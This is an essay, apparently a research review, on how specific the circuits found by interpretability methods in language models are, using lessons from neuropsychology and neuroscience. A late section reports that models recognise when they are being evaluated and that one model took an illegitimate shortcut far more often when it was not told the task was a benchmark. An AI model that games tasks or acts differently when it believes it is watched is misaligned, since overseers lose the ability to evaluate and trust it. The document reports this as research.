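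The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber faced this problem in the 1950s. He knew that damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell visual patterns apart, and wanted to know whether the lobes were specialized for this. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains why testing one other ability was not enough. Even if patients could still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve touch as well, because the touch task might be easier and so survive the same damage. Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats. Destroying more than 15 percent of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed their running of a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing up to half of the cortex. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives an everyday example. Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally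 but have trouble running, even though walking also uses the knee.

Teuber's solution was to look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms vision but spares touch, and damage to another does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

The best-known example involves H.M., who could not form lasting memories but could repeat six digits in order. Most psychologists in the 1960s believed that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, and H.M. fitted that theory well enough. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Tim Shallice about K.F., a patient with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases persuaded many researchers that information can reach long-term memory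 without passing through short-term memory.

Shallice later showed that a double dissociation can mislead if researchers define it loosely. Suppose a single system carries out both tasks, and as damage to it increases, performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
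| Patient B, severe damage | 5 | 20 |

Patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, even when they differ only in how much damage they have. In that case, A beats B on both tasks. Shallice therefore wanted each patient to outperform the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce that pattern as long as more damage never improves performance.

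### Plaut's network

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed that even a proper double dissociation need not come from separate modules. He wanted to explain patients who had trouble reading particular kinds of words. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), one patient, C.A.V., read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while another, P.W., read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. These scores meet Shallice's stricter requirement, and the obvious explanation was that the brain has separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

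Plaut used an artificial network that had learned to read 40 words. It converted letters into a pattern of semantic features, such as "living" or "found in kitchens". A set of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the semantic units and pulled an imprecise pattern toward the meaning of a known word. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones. Removing connections from the letters mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

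Both kinds of word used both sets of connections. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words had more features than abstract words, which let them make better use of the clean-up loop and depend less on the connections from the letters. The network had a division of labor between the two sets of connections, but neither set was dedicated to abstract or concrete words.

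Random damage in either place could also produce either deficit, depending on which connections were removed. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network without hidden units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections in one place at a time. Damage between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the semantic units harmed concrete words more in nearly every case. Damage to a single site therefore reproduced the double dissociation only when that site was the connections between letters and meanings.

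McClelland and Lupyan found another double dissociation in a network that learned English past tenses. When they removed 80 percent of its connections before training, it learned 75 percent of regular past tenses and 22 percent of irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending in much of the training, to mimic a child who has trouble hearing it, the network got 38 percent of the regular forms and 97 percent of the irregular ones right. The intact network produced both kinds perfectly with a single mechanism.

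### Replies to Plaut

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two places Plaut damaged do contribute differently to abstract and concrete words, and the double dissociation correctly showed that difference. The only mistake was to label one place "abstract" and the other "concrete".

The small size of such networks is a more serious problem. When a network has few units, each can act almost as a module of its own, and losing one can change the output unpredictably. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that double dissociations of this kind disappeared in larger networks, leaving only a tendency for irregular items to fail first. Avoiding the problem could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had 10 units each. Their small size makes the occasional reversed deficits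 less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the average difference between the two sites, which has a clear cause.

Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network arose by chance, as the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who damages a hundred networks at random and looks for one extreme case in each direction will probably find both. Malharin and colleagues are open to this criticism because they counted a double dissociation whenever some copies fell on each side of equal performance. Neuropsychologists who publish reports of single striking patients are open to it too.

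Bullinaria eventually got a double dissociation from a large network without modules, but only by making the irregular items appear about 30 times as often as the regular ones in training. Even then, only particular amounts of damage produced the effect.

Davies replies that neuropsychologists never treated the double dissociation as proof of separate modules. They infer separate modules when that is the best available explanation, and networks like Plaut's add alternative explanations to rule out. Chater, on the other side of the debate, similarly says that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and in light of other evidence. This seems the right standard for circuits too. A double dissociation between two circuits would show that two tasks depend on different parts to different degrees, which is less than the labels "addition circuit" and "IOI circuit" suggest. If researchers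 cannot find even that, they have little reason to use the labels.

### Reverse inference

Brain imaging leads to the same problem, even though it involves no brain damage. A researcher sees activity in a region during some task, recalls that the region is active when people use language, and concludes that the task involves language. Poldrack (2006) calls this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* The inference is weak whenever the region is also active for other reasons.

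Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of language studies and 60 percent of other studies, and half of all studies concern language. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a study concerns language, given that the region is active:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57

The activity raises the probability only from 50 to 57 percent, even though the region is active in most language studies.

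Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to calculate how strongly activity in Broca's area, which neuroscientists have associated with language since the 19th century, indicates that a task involves language. A cube 20 millimeters wide in that area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19 percent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8 percent). If the probability that a task involved language was 50 percent beforehand, activity in the cube raised it to 69 percent. That multiplied the odds by 2.3, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence. Smaller regions were more informative. A cube 4 millimeters wide multiplied the odds by 4.5, and one 40 millimeters wide multiplied them by 1.7.

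Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with a circuit. If an MLP block appears in the circuits for nearly every task, they learn almost nothing about how the model does IOI from finding it in the IOI circuit. To interpret that finding, they need to know how often the block appears in the circuits for other tasks. Poldrack's results with cubes suggest that smaller parts, such as neurons, may be more specific to a task than whole blocks.

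### Testing circuits against other tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured this directly. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B. They chose six tasks:

- addition of two-digit numbers
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about an object's color, which the prompt states
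- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions

For each task, they scored the model's parts on 1,000 prompts, using two methods that estimate the effect of patching without patching every part separately. EAP-IG multiplies the difference in a part's activity between a clean and a corrupt prompt by the output's sensitivity to that part, averaged over several steps between the two prompts. RelP uses a similar product but calculates the sensitivity with modified rules. The task's circuit consisted of every part that scored in the top 10 percent on at least half the prompts. They did this once with components and once with single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

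They measure consistency as the average share of each prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 heads and MLP blocks in total, and 16 of them are in the task's circuit, that prompt's share is 80 percent.

To measure necessity, they zero-ablated the circuit and compared the result with a capacity-matched control, which is a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same number of parts of each type. Removing many parts harms a model whatever they do, and the control is meant to account for that:

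necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 90 percent intact, 80 percent without the control set and 35 percent without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5.

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the other five:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

Here Δ(A, B) is the number of percentage points that task A loses when task B's circuit is ablated. Suppose addition loses 60 points without its own circuit, and 55, 60, 62, 58 and 60 points without each of the others. The average loss from the others is 59, so the gap is 1 point and the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. If addition lost only 30 points on average without the other circuits, the gap would be 30.

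| Parts | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but barely specific. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but a typical prompt's circuit shared only about one neuron in 25 with the circuit for its task. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the pattern. The gaps under mean ablation were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

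### What was in the component circuits

The result is less surprising given what the component circuits contained. EAP-IG gave high scores to MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 percent of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10 percent of the model's components has about 24 of them, so the circuits for different tasks had to be nearly the same. In both Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, so removing either one did the same damage. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would also destroy almost any ability.

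Li and Subramani's counts also give reason to doubt the control for these circuits. The addition circuit contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. That left too few MLP blocks for a matching control set, so the necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing heads. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

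RelP chose fewer MLP blocks, and its component circuits did little more harm than random sets. The gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

These results show that component circuits found this way are not specific, but they don't show the same for every component circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, left all the MLP blocks running when they tested their 26 heads in GPT-2 Small. Much smaller circuits may also be more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of components for each prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

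The two scoring methods also disagreed about which parts make up a task's circuit. For the same task, their component circuits shared on average only 23 percent of their combined parts, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. The choice of method thus affected a circuit more than the choice of task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 16 percent, even though both sets of circuits were specific.

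### Addition and IOI

Circuits with low specificity could still have a specialized core if each combined shared parts with a few of its own. Li and Subramani checked this by splitting each pair of component circuits into the parts they had in common and the parts found in only one. They used only components that qualified for the circuit on every prompt.

Addition depended on components found only in its circuit. Ablating them removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. The other five tasks depended most on shared components, and ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, ablating the exclusive components did little more damage than ablating a control set. Li and Subramani suggest that these components may be noise from the scoring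 method, or may contribute to the task without being able to support it alone.

Among the neuron circuits, only IOI's could be ablated without lowering accuracy. Li and Subramani found a possible reason when they repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would be both consistent and specific. Ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating the top features for each individual prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

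Consistency can be low even when the model follows exactly the same procedure in different sentences. A feature for "Mary", for example, will not recur in a sentence about Alice and Bob. Counting recurring neurons or features therefore tends to discard the ones that carry the content of the answer. Comparing roles would be fairer, for instance by treating every neuron that adds the correct name as the same part, but someone would have to identify the roles first.

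On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Their average consistency was 17 percent, compared with 9 percent for neurons in the same model and at least 91 percent for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where consistency rose from 4 to 41 percent. The average specificity gap was 28 percent of the model's normal accuracy for features and 30 percent for neurons. The clear advantage of the feature circuits was their size, about a tenth that of the neuron circuits. Using a larger set of features did not improve consistency.

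Differences in circuit size could also distort the specificity gap, because removing a task's own circuit would look especially damaging if that circuit were unusually large. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuits ranged from roughly 170 neurons for ARC Challenge to almost 6,900 for CopyColors. Size may therefore exaggerate the gap for CopyColors, but it can't explain the gap for ARC Challenge, where removing those 170 neurons cut accuracy by more than half.

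### Shared parts and poor transfer

Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's component circuit harms other tasks about as much as the task itself. Yet Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for addition fails completely when used for entity binding. If the tasks depend on the same parts, one might expect either circuit to work for both.

The two results are compatible because one study tested necessity and the other tested sufficiency. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 both need a set of general parts, G. Task 1 also needs a part S1, and task 2 also needs a part S2.

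| Experiment | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate circuit 1 (G and S1) | Fails | Fails |
| Ablate circuit 2 (G and S2) | Fails | Fails |
| Keep only circuit 1 | Works | Fails |
| Keep only circuit 2 | Fails | Works |
| Keep only G | Fails | Fails |
| Ablate only S1 | Fails | Works |
| Ablate only S2 | Works | Fails |

Ablating either circuit destroys both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero. Transfer still fails, because neither circuit supports the other task. G is necessary for both tasks but not sufficient for either. The last two rows form a double dissociation, which a researcher would miss by ablating only whole circuits.

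Addition fits this example well. For the other tasks, Li and Subramani found no equivalent of S1 among the components. The equivalent may be a group of neurons inside a shared component, such as an MLP block that both tasks use for different purposes, or it may be a connection between components. Rai and colleagues selected edges, so two of their circuits could contain the same components but connect them differently. Ablating a component hides such a difference because it removes all the component's connections at once. The studies used different models and only partly overlapping tasks, so nobody has yet confirmed this explanation on a single set of circuits.

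### A poor method or general-purpose parts?

The lack of specificity could mean that the method fails. The model may have distinct mechanisms for distinct tasks, but whole heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse to separate them. The neuron results support this explanation, since the same models had much more specific circuits on the same tasks once the researchers divided the blocks into neurons. The abundance of MLP blocks in the EAP-IG circuits also supports it.

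The alternative is that networks reuse general-purpose parts. The method would then have found those parts correctly, and only the label "circuit for addition" would be wrong. Researchers had found signs of reuse well before this study. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about colored objects, and found that 78 percent of the attention heads were the same. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) reported a sub-circuit shared by related sequence-continuation tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations, and could combine them to represent more complex operations.

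Those researchers took the shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that component circuits also overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. An overlap is therefore evidence of a shared algorithm only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks. Poldrack made the same point about Broca's area. The objection is weaker against the 78 percent figure, though, because that figure counts attention heads, whereas most of the overlap in the EAP-IG circuits comes from MLP blocks.

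Li and Subramani also found that the circuits for all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B had 17 components in common, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. At the last token of the prompt, one of these heads directed 76 percent of its attention to the marker that begins every text, a common pattern for a head that is having little effect. Another directed 74 percent to the body of the prompt, much of it to the words the task depends on: the digits in addition, the names in IOI, and "true" and "false" in Boolean logic. This second head could be a general-purpose part that finds the relevant words in any prompt, but Li and Subramani observed only where it attends, in 16 prompts per task, and did not test what it contributes.

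The microprocessor had general-purpose parts of both kinds, such as the clock and the adder. Knowing that a program needs the clock doesn't help explain what the program computes, but knowing that it uses the adder at a certain step does. If ablating a part stops every task, that result doesn't show whether the part is more like the clock or the adder. Some of the shared MLP blocks may be like the clock, for instance if they only convert words into a form that later layers can use.

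Current evidence favors a mixture of the two readings. The component results depend heavily on the method, while the neuron results show that some tasks rely on certain parts of the models more than other tasks do. Tasks also seem to reuse parts in meaningful ways. At the neuron level, the circuits for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge shared 35 to 56 percent of their combined neurons, whereas no other pair shared more than 19 percent. With RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the science questions also overlapped heavily, and those tasks have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

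### Consequences for editing a model

Deleting a component circuit like those from EAP-IG would be a very bad way to remove only a dangerous ability from a model, because it would harm unrelated abilities about as much as the target.

Neuron circuits are better but still far from precise. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of its accuracy on CopyColors and the two sets of science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26 to 31 percent on average for these four tasks. By the specificity gap, this would be a success, but a user who lost a quarter of the model's ability in science because someone had deleted its arithmetic would probably disagree. When consistency is low, the unwanted ability may instead survive the deletion. The neurons or features that recur across prompts may represent only the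 format of the request, as they seem to for IOI, in which case deleting them would leave the ability untouched.

Li and Subramani draw a similar lesson for methods that edit facts by changing particular weights, because the same weights may support many tasks. This fits the finding that locating a fact does not reliably show where to edit it. They also cite a 2023 study by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, which found that edits often have unintended effects on other outputs. Steering methods, which leave a model's components in place, are less prone to this problem. Whatever the method, anyone editing a model should measure the damage to a broad range of unrelated tasks and compare it with the damage from a random change of the same size.

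### Experiments that would decide between the readings

The most direct test would be to divide the shared MLP blocks. A researcher could take one block that both addition and the science questions need, find the neurons that matter for each, and ablate the two groups separately. If ablating each group harmed mainly its own task, the block would contain two mechanisms that the component-level method had merged. If the same neurons mattered for both tasks, reuse would be the better explanation. Even a clean double dissociation might reflect a division of labor within one mechanism, as in Plaut's network, so ablating the groups would also need to have the same effect on new tasks chosen in advance.

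Replacing a part's signal can show whether the part is instructive or permissive, and the same test could also distinguish an adder from a clock. The head in Llama that attends to relevant words would be convenient to test. A researcher could redirect its attention from one name to the other in an IOI sentence, and from one number to another in an addition problem. If the head retrieves information for later parts to use, the answers in both tasks should change predictably.

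Apart from the multiple-choice questions, Li and Subramani's six tasks were not designed to share particular operations. A better set would include pairs of tasks that need the same operation in very different formats, such as copying a name from a story and copying a number from a table, and pairs with the same format but different operations. Circuits should overlap more in the first kind of pair if the model reuses operations, and more in the second if it reuses parts that only process the format. The circuits should also be the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and the result should hold for more than one scoring method.

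The results might differ for larger models. Li and Subramani suggest that a model with more than 4 billion parameters may have enough capacity for each task to have a circuit that is both stable across the task's examples and distinct from other tasks' circuits. They did not test tasks that require several steps or a long answer.

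## Whether narrow test tasks show how a system ordinarily works

Pairs of tasks that share an operation but not a format would show more clearly which parts a model reuses. But researchers would still have made up these tasks, and a system may handle made-up tasks differently from its ordinary work. The two 2017 critiques of neuroscience conflict on this point. Jonas and Kording want tasks that isolate one operation, because otherwise researchers can't interpret the effect of a lesion. Krakauer and colleagues warn that an artificial task may evoke brain activity that the animal never uses in natural behavior.

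### Isolated operations and natural behavior

Jonas and Kording call their three games a "naturalistic behavior of the chip" and say that using only these games limited their experiments. In natural behavior, many operations occur together. A hunting animal, for example, looks, listens and runs within the same second. If these always occur together, no amount of recording will separate the parts that serve each one, but an artificial task can. Mazzoni and Krakauer used a cursor that veered off course to separate strategy from automatic learning. Watching people reach for cups, where this never happens, would probably not have revealed the two processes.

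The opposing argument is that a brain can produce far more patterns of activity than it uses in its natural environment, and a sufficiently unnatural task may evoke one of the unused patterns. A researcher can then find the parts that are necessary for the task and get the same result in other animals, because the mechanism is real, but still learn nothing about how the animal lives. Krakauer and colleagues therefore don't call a coordinated response to a stimulus a behavior until the researcher has found out what it does for the animal in its habitat. Rodents, for instance, run for cover when a hawk dives toward them but ignore birds of similar size that fly straight over. Someone who tested only a shape passing overhead might conclude that rodents have no defense against birds.

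Krakauer and colleagues credit many of the most productive moments in neuroscience to controlled experiments in which researchers found an ingenious way to simplify an animal's world. But they want a check that the simplified version still works as the real one does. Young zebrafish offer one. When a young zebrafish detects prey, its eyes turn toward each other, which they do in no other behavior. Researchers learned this by watching fish swim freely. They can now hold a fish still, show it artificial prey on a small screen and count how often its eyes converge. If the eyes rarely converge, the fish is probably not hunting, regardless of its neural activity.

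Results from an unnatural task can hold for natural behavior. Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast between the effects of silencing and lasting damage in rats trained to press a lever as in zebra finches singing their natural song.

### Electric fish

Weakly electric fish surround themselves with an oscillating electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort it. When two fish discharge at the same frequency, they interfere with each other, so each shifts its frequency away from the other's. In 1963, Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda produced this response with a very artificial setup. They put a fish in a small tank, recorded its field, shifted the frequency slightly and fed the signal back. The fish reliably changed its discharge frequency, as if another fish were nearby. Walter Heiligenberg later traced the circuits behind the response from the senses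 to the muscles. Krakauer and colleagues call the result perhaps the most complete understanding of any such circuit in a vertebrate.

Researchers then continued to study these fish by distorting the field across the whole body. Real prey is small and distorts the field at only one spot. A whole-body distortion resembles the field of another fish, and the fish treated it as communication. Researchers fully understood this only after they tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and used models to compute the signal that reached the brain during the hunt. When they began applying local distortions like those caused by prey, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes these signals differently from whole-body ones.

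Krakauer and colleagues tell this story to argue for studying behavior carefully, and it supports them. It would have been wrong to describe the earlier results as showing how the fish senses prey, even if every recording was accurate. But the focal distortions were also artificial, and just as controlled as the whole-body ones. The earlier experiments went wrong because nobody had checked which natural signal the artificial one resembled. Krakauer and colleagues' advice is therefore separate from Jonas and Kording's, which is about how many operations a task uses. A focal distortion can satisfy that advice and also resemble something the system meets in ordinary life, as Krakauer and colleagues recommend.

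### What is ordinary for a language model

The nearest equivalents of natural conditions for a language model are the text it learned to predict and, for many models, its use by people. By this standard, the sentence about Mary and John is fairly natural, since people write sentences like it. The copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used is much less natural, because its prompts are strings of unrelated words. They chose it because it depends very little on meaning. When they changed how common the words were, they could be fairly confident that no difference in topic or grammar explained the results.

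Templates have a similar advantage, because a researcher can change one name without changing anything else. Ordinary text rarely allows this. In a passage such as "Mary had been talking about her birthday for weeks, and when John finally arrived with the parcel he handed it to", the next word could be "Mary" or "her". The birthday, the pronouns and the parcel all suggest that Mary will receive it. If a researcher changes one of these clues, the others still favor the same answer, and the passage may stop making sense.

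In an IOI sentence, little besides the order and repetition of the names indicates the answer. A circuit found on such sentences may describe what GPT-2 does when it has only those clues, but it does not show how much weight the model gives them when other clues are present.

Interpretability researchers can investigate this directly by running a template and a million words of ordinary text through the same frozen model and checking whether the activity the template produces also occurs on the ordinary text.

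### Harmless sentences on which the IOI circuit fails

A circuit can fail even on inputs that fit its template. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, was an early test of this on three published circuits: the 2022 circuit for IOI; one for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 completes a range of years; and one for a small model that predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

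Most earlier tests had measured how well a circuit matched the full model on average. An average can hide rare failures. If a circuit matches the model perfectly on 98 percent of sentences and fails completely on the rest, its average looks excellent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases instead. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupt ones to make a million pairs for each task, replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the corrupt prompt, and compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's. Their measure was the KL divergence:

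D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the full model gives to a word, q is the probability the circuit gives to it, and the sum covers every possible next word. D is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In earlier tests of the IOI circuit, the corrupt sentence had the same object and place as the clean one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let any clean sentence be paired with any corrupt one, so these details could differ. They argue this is fair because, in the published explanation, no part of the circuit depends on the object or place. If that explanation were complete, changing these details outside the circuit should not matter.

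| Circuit | Average divergence, matched pairs | Average divergence, free pairs | Worst free pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Changing the object and place evidently mattered, because matching them lowered the average for IOI considerably. But the worst matched pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average.

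The ten worst free pairs for IOI all have harmless clean sentences, such as "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The full model predicted the right name in all ten, but the circuit's top prediction was "them" in eight. That word makes sense in the corrupt sentences, where two people go somewhere and a third gives a drink or a snack. So parts outside the circuit were carrying information from the corrupt sentence to the output, and the circuit could not override it.

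Six of the ten sentences mention a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts outside the circuit stay dormant until a romantic object appears. The other four mention a basketball, which fits this idea badly. In all ten, the person receiving the object has a conventionally female name, and every name in the corrupt sentences is conventionally male. The model may use gender in a way the circuit leaves out. Ten cases are too few to decide between these explanations, but a researcher could separate them by varying the objects and names independently.

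The predicted words are better evidence of failure than the divergence scores, which are harder to interpret. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit still ranked the right name first. Suppose the model gave "Allison" a probability of 90 percent and the circuit gave it 40 percent. That name would add only 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.73 to the divergence, but the published figure for the pair is 13.50.

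The circuit for the Python task had a different weakness. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same corrupt prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. The greater-than circuit was much more reliable, and its first choice matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Those cases were also predictable, because they combined a clean prompt that allows very few answers, such as numbers above 94, with a corrupt prompt that allows almost any. A circuit found with a narrow task can therefore be reliable across that task.

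### From the template to other text

These failures are evidence that the IOI circuit does not fully explain how the model handles IOI sentences. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not test. The two researchers expect the mismatch to be larger there, which seems likely because it already varies with whether John gives away a kiss or a computer. Their 2024 study tested a 2022 circuit in a very small model, so it cannot show how well circuits made of neurons or features would do. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, so the problem is not limited to IOI.

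Testing more sentences from the template helps only up to a point. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many are enough to put a limit on the worst failures. A researcher draws n pairs at random, ranks them by divergence, and takes the score slightly above the percentile of interest. The chance that this score is at least as high as the true percentile p is:

F(⌈(p + ε) × n⌉ − 1; n, p)

F is the cumulative binomial distribution, and ε is the margin the researcher adds above the target percentile. With 1,282 pairs, the score at the sample's 96th percentile has a 95 percent chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. The researcher needs 31,236 pairs to bound all but the worst one in a thousand scores with 99.9 percent confidence and a smaller margin.

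That is a small number for a computer, but the guarantee covers only pairs drawn in the same way. If the dataset contains eight objects, even a million pairs provide no guarantee about a ninth. Ordinary text varies in far more ways than any template, and nobody has a list of the ways that matter.

Testing a circuit on ordinary text is also difficult because a passage has no obvious corrupt version. If the researcher substitutes activity from an unrelated passage, almost everything changes. Substitution can do a lot of damage even in the free pairs for IOI, where only the names, object and place differ. A low score on ordinary text might therefore reflect the substitution more than any weakness in the circuit.

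### When a model recognizes a test

More capable models may treat a test as a test, a difficulty that almost certainly does not arise with GPT-2 Small. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI has also found that all the models in one set of tests could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted.

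One small experiment suggests that considering the possibility of a test can change what a model does, though it need not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could take an illegitimate shortcut, and it did so in 34 percent of runs. When an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures behavior, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

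Anthropic has looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it recognizes tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit, Anthropic's judge model linked these signs to a specific choice that Mythos made. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), this gives little idea of what Mythos would otherwise have chosen.

A circuit found on test prompts may therefore describe only how a model behaves when it classifies the prompt as a test. Activation patching would not reveal this, because the clean and corrupt prompts usually resemble tests equally. A component that detects tests would be equally active in both runs, so patching it would have little effect, even if the rest of the mechanism depended on it. To check for this, a researcher would have to repeat the experiment with the same problem in a prompt that resembles real use.

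### Combining narrow and natural inputs

Editing ordinary text can provide some of the benefits of both kinds of input. A researcher collects passages in which two people appear and the model strongly predicts one of their names. Selecting passages by what the model predicts avoids writing another template. The researcher then changes one mention of a name, checks that the passage still makes sense, and uses the original and edited passages as the clean and corrupt prompts. Using names of the same gender would keep the pronouns consistent. The two prompts differ in one respect, as they would in a template, but they keep the other clues that ordinary text contains.

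The important quantity is the share of the edit's effect that passes through the known circuit. Suppose changing a name in the templates shifts the logit difference by 6, and patching only the circuit's heads reproduces 5 of that, or 83 percent. In ordinary passages, the same kind of edit might shift the logit difference by only 3, because other clues support the original answer. If the heads reproduce 2.5 of the 3, the share is still 83 percent. Repetition then matters less in ordinary text than in the templates, but mostly the same heads handle it, which would favor Jonas and Kording's advice. If the heads reproduce only 0.5, or 17 percent, the model handles repeated names in ordinary text mostly by other means, and Krakauer and colleagues' warning would apply.

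A low share would need checking before accepting the second interpretation, because the edit might have changed something besides the repetition, or backup heads might have altered the result. The researcher could shorten the passages step by step to a bare sentence like the template. If the share rises gradually as clues disappear, the circuit is probably one contributor among several. If it jumps when the passage matches the template's exact wording, the circuit may depend on that wording. The researcher should report results for the worst passages as well as the average.

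A researcher can instead start with natural inputs and design the narrow task afterward, as the researchers did when they tracked hunting fish before applying focal signals. For a language model, this would mean recording the name mover heads on ordinary text to find when they have the largest effect. The heads might copy place names or technical terms as often as people's names. The researcher could then write template prompts for each use.

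Natural inputs cannot replace narrow ones, though. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues misjudged one of Haiku's addition features from examples of ordinary text and found the mistake only when they tested it on a complete grid of sums. This is the reverse of the fish case, in which a natural behavior led to a corrected interpretation of an artificial signal.
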